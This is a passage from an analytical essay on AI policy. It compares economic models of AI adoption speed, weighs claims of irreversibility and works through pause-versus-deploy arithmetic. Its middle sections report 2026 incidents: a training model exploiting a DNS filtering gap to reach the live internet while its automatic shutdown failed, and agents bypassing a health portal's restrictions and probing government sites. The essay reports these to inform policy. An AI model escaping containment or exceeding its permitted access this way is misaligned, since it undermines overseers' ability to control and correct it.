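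Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. One of their remedies is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bar high-risk sectors from using it until a set date. Such a rule limits where people use AI but lets anyone build it, so the model supports temporary restrictions on use much more directly than restrictions on design. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it, since nobody knows the true values of the quantities in the model.

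### Gans's reply

The case for waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans questioned this assumption. He called this kind of learning "lab learning" and compared it with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only by using the technology. In his model, the chance of noticing a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

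The table gives his results for how learning should change the speed of early adoption, compared with a world where nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
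| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The two-period example with a harm of 15 belongs in the top left. Without learning, deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 6%. If people learn by deploying and can stop, the threshold rises to about 12%. A pessimist who puts the chance at 10% should deploy purely for what people will learn.

A pessimist should sometimes try AI even when adoption is irreversible. Suppose the chance of harm is 7%. Deploying everywhere for two periods is worth −0.24, which is worse than never deploying. But if 44% of the economy adopts AI irrevocably and the rest follows only if nobody has noticed any harm, the total value is about +0.09. This conclusion is fragile, because at a 10% chance of harm no amount of irrevocable adoption is worthwhile.

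Gans's argument applies best to harms that depend on how people respond. Laboratory tests can measure how well a model writes essays, but not whether pupils will study less over several years because of it. By contrast, testers can check before release whether a model could help someone make a virus. Gans mainly discusses job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he describes as similar to harms from earlier information technology, and he treats worries about AGI separately. His case for faster adoption is therefore weakest for the most severe possible harms.

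He also points out that people need an alternative to correct an error, so he would fund research on neglected designs they could switch to if the leading one proved harmful. Preparing to limit harm, for instance through better computer security, can partly replace learning. In Gans's model, such preparation reduces the need to adopt a technology quickly just to find out what goes wrong.

### Learning from systems that nobody releases

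Waiting is valuable only if people can learn in the meantime. Researchers can still build and study a system when only its release is banned, but a ban on building it leaves them only weaker systems to study. This was part of Nora Belrose's objection to a pause. The loss of learning is the strongest use of Wildavsky's argument against design restrictions, and also a reason to prefer restrictions on release wherever those would be enough.

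Limited use inside a company can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. When staff began using it, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had learned. As Gans argues, some learning required use, but OpenAI could do it without a public release.

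However, a ban on release would not contain an error that happens during training, as OpenAI found that autumn.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training a research model to answer questions by searching a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot on the live internet.

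TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the September run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the stricter procedures that OpenAI had adopted after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Staff had to pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The September run therefore went on for about two hours longer than the company's rule allowed.

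OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the pause ended on 1 October and that a central system can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also barred internet access during frontier training.

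People noticed, survived and corrected this error, much as Wildavsky would have hoped. The incident also shows the weakness of relying on proof in advance. OpenAI had a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, but it wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A written argument at least lets people see which assumption was wrong. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning continues, while admitting that it would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

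The episode doesn't show that people could stop a more dangerous system. This model was trying to get help with a question, and a system trying to avoid shutdown could have used those two and a half hours differently. OpenAI could also stop the run because it was on the company's own computers, which would not be true of a model that had copied itself elsewhere or whose weights were public.

People can also be slow to notice such errors. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September. The July attack showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That lesson did not prevent another incident two months later, when a model got out through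 a gap that nobody had closed. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to pause training again.

Wildavsky might reply that engineers always find faults one at a time. That is reassuring only if containment improves faster than models' ability to escape. A series of recoveries is weak evidence about the worst case. If each incident had a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, there would still be a 35% chance of getting through ten incidents without a disaster.

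### Four things said to be irreversible

Supporters and opponents of restriction both warn of mistakes that nobody can undo. Their four main examples differ in what would be permanent and what people could still do about it.

| Example | What people could not undo | What they might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The existence of private copies | Strengthen defences against the model |
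| Loss of control over a system | In the worst case, the system's hold on events | In the worst case, nothing |
| Entrenched power | The rulers' control of force, perhaps for generations | Resist, or get help from abroad |
| Regulation that is never repealed | Harm that the banned systems would have prevented | Repeal it after all |

The claim about published weights is the best supported, since nobody can recall a file from millions of computers. But the harm is not always permanent, because programmers can fix the software flaws that a model exploits, and an old model becomes less dangerous as defences improve. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, however, the deaths could not be undone. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument against publishing models capable of such harm, but a weak one against publishing ordinary models.

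Developers can also make part of the trial reversible. A company can first offer a model through its own service, watch for misuse, and publish the weights later if nothing serious happens. Testers would still have to check what the model can do with its refusals trained away. If they find a problem, the company can keep the weights private.

The case that harm would be irreversible is strongest for the worst form of loss of control, but there is also the least evidence that this will happen. If a system could prevent people from correcting it, trial and error would no longer be possible. So far people have regained control each time. The disagreement is largely about whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If they do, researchers can learn from minor errors and prepare for serious ones. If the ability to hide from people or resist them appears only in stronger systems,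 people may be unable to recover from the first serious error. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle this because they involved only weaker systems.

Entrenched power would be especially harmful because it would make other mistakes harder to correct. Wildavsky called throwing the rascals out the essence of democracy, since it is how voters eliminate error. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the obedience of their soldiers, so history does not show that entrenched power lasts forever. The fear that AI could free rulers from depending on soldiers' obedience is reasonable, but it is still a forecast. A licensing state might entrench itself, but so might a company that won an unrestricted race, so the fear of permanence gives no reason to choose between the two policies until someone shows which makes entrenchment more likely.

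Of the mistakes discussed here, a bad regulation is the easiest to reverse. The United States repealed its constitutional prohibition of alcohol after almost 14 years, and the Commerce Department dropped its rule on exporting model weights after four months. The greater danger is that nobody notices the mistake. People whom a forbidden system would have saved never find out, so they can't complain as the victims of a harmful system can. Legislators may therefore keep a bad ban for decades without much pressure to end it, and any deaths it causes in the meantime are as permanent as those from a dangerous system.

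The two-period example can be extended to compare these fears. Suppose the system would last ten periods, with a harmful one again costing 15 in each. Let *u* be the probability that people can't stop a harmful system, and *s* the probability that a one-period pause becomes permanent. Deploying at once is worth 7.5 − 13.5*u*. A pause during which research reveals the truth is worth 8.1 × (1 − *s*). The pause is therefore better only if

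*s* < 0.074 + 1.67*u*.

If people can always stop a harmful system, a pause becomes the worse choice once the chance that it never ends reaches about 7%. If they would fail to stop the system one time in ten, that threshold rises to about 24%. Both figures assume that research finds the answer in a single period, which favours the pause. Legislators can lower *s*, the chance that a pause never ends, by giving it an expiry date. Developers can lower *u*, the chance that a harmful system cannot be stopped, by testing their shutdown systems before they need them.
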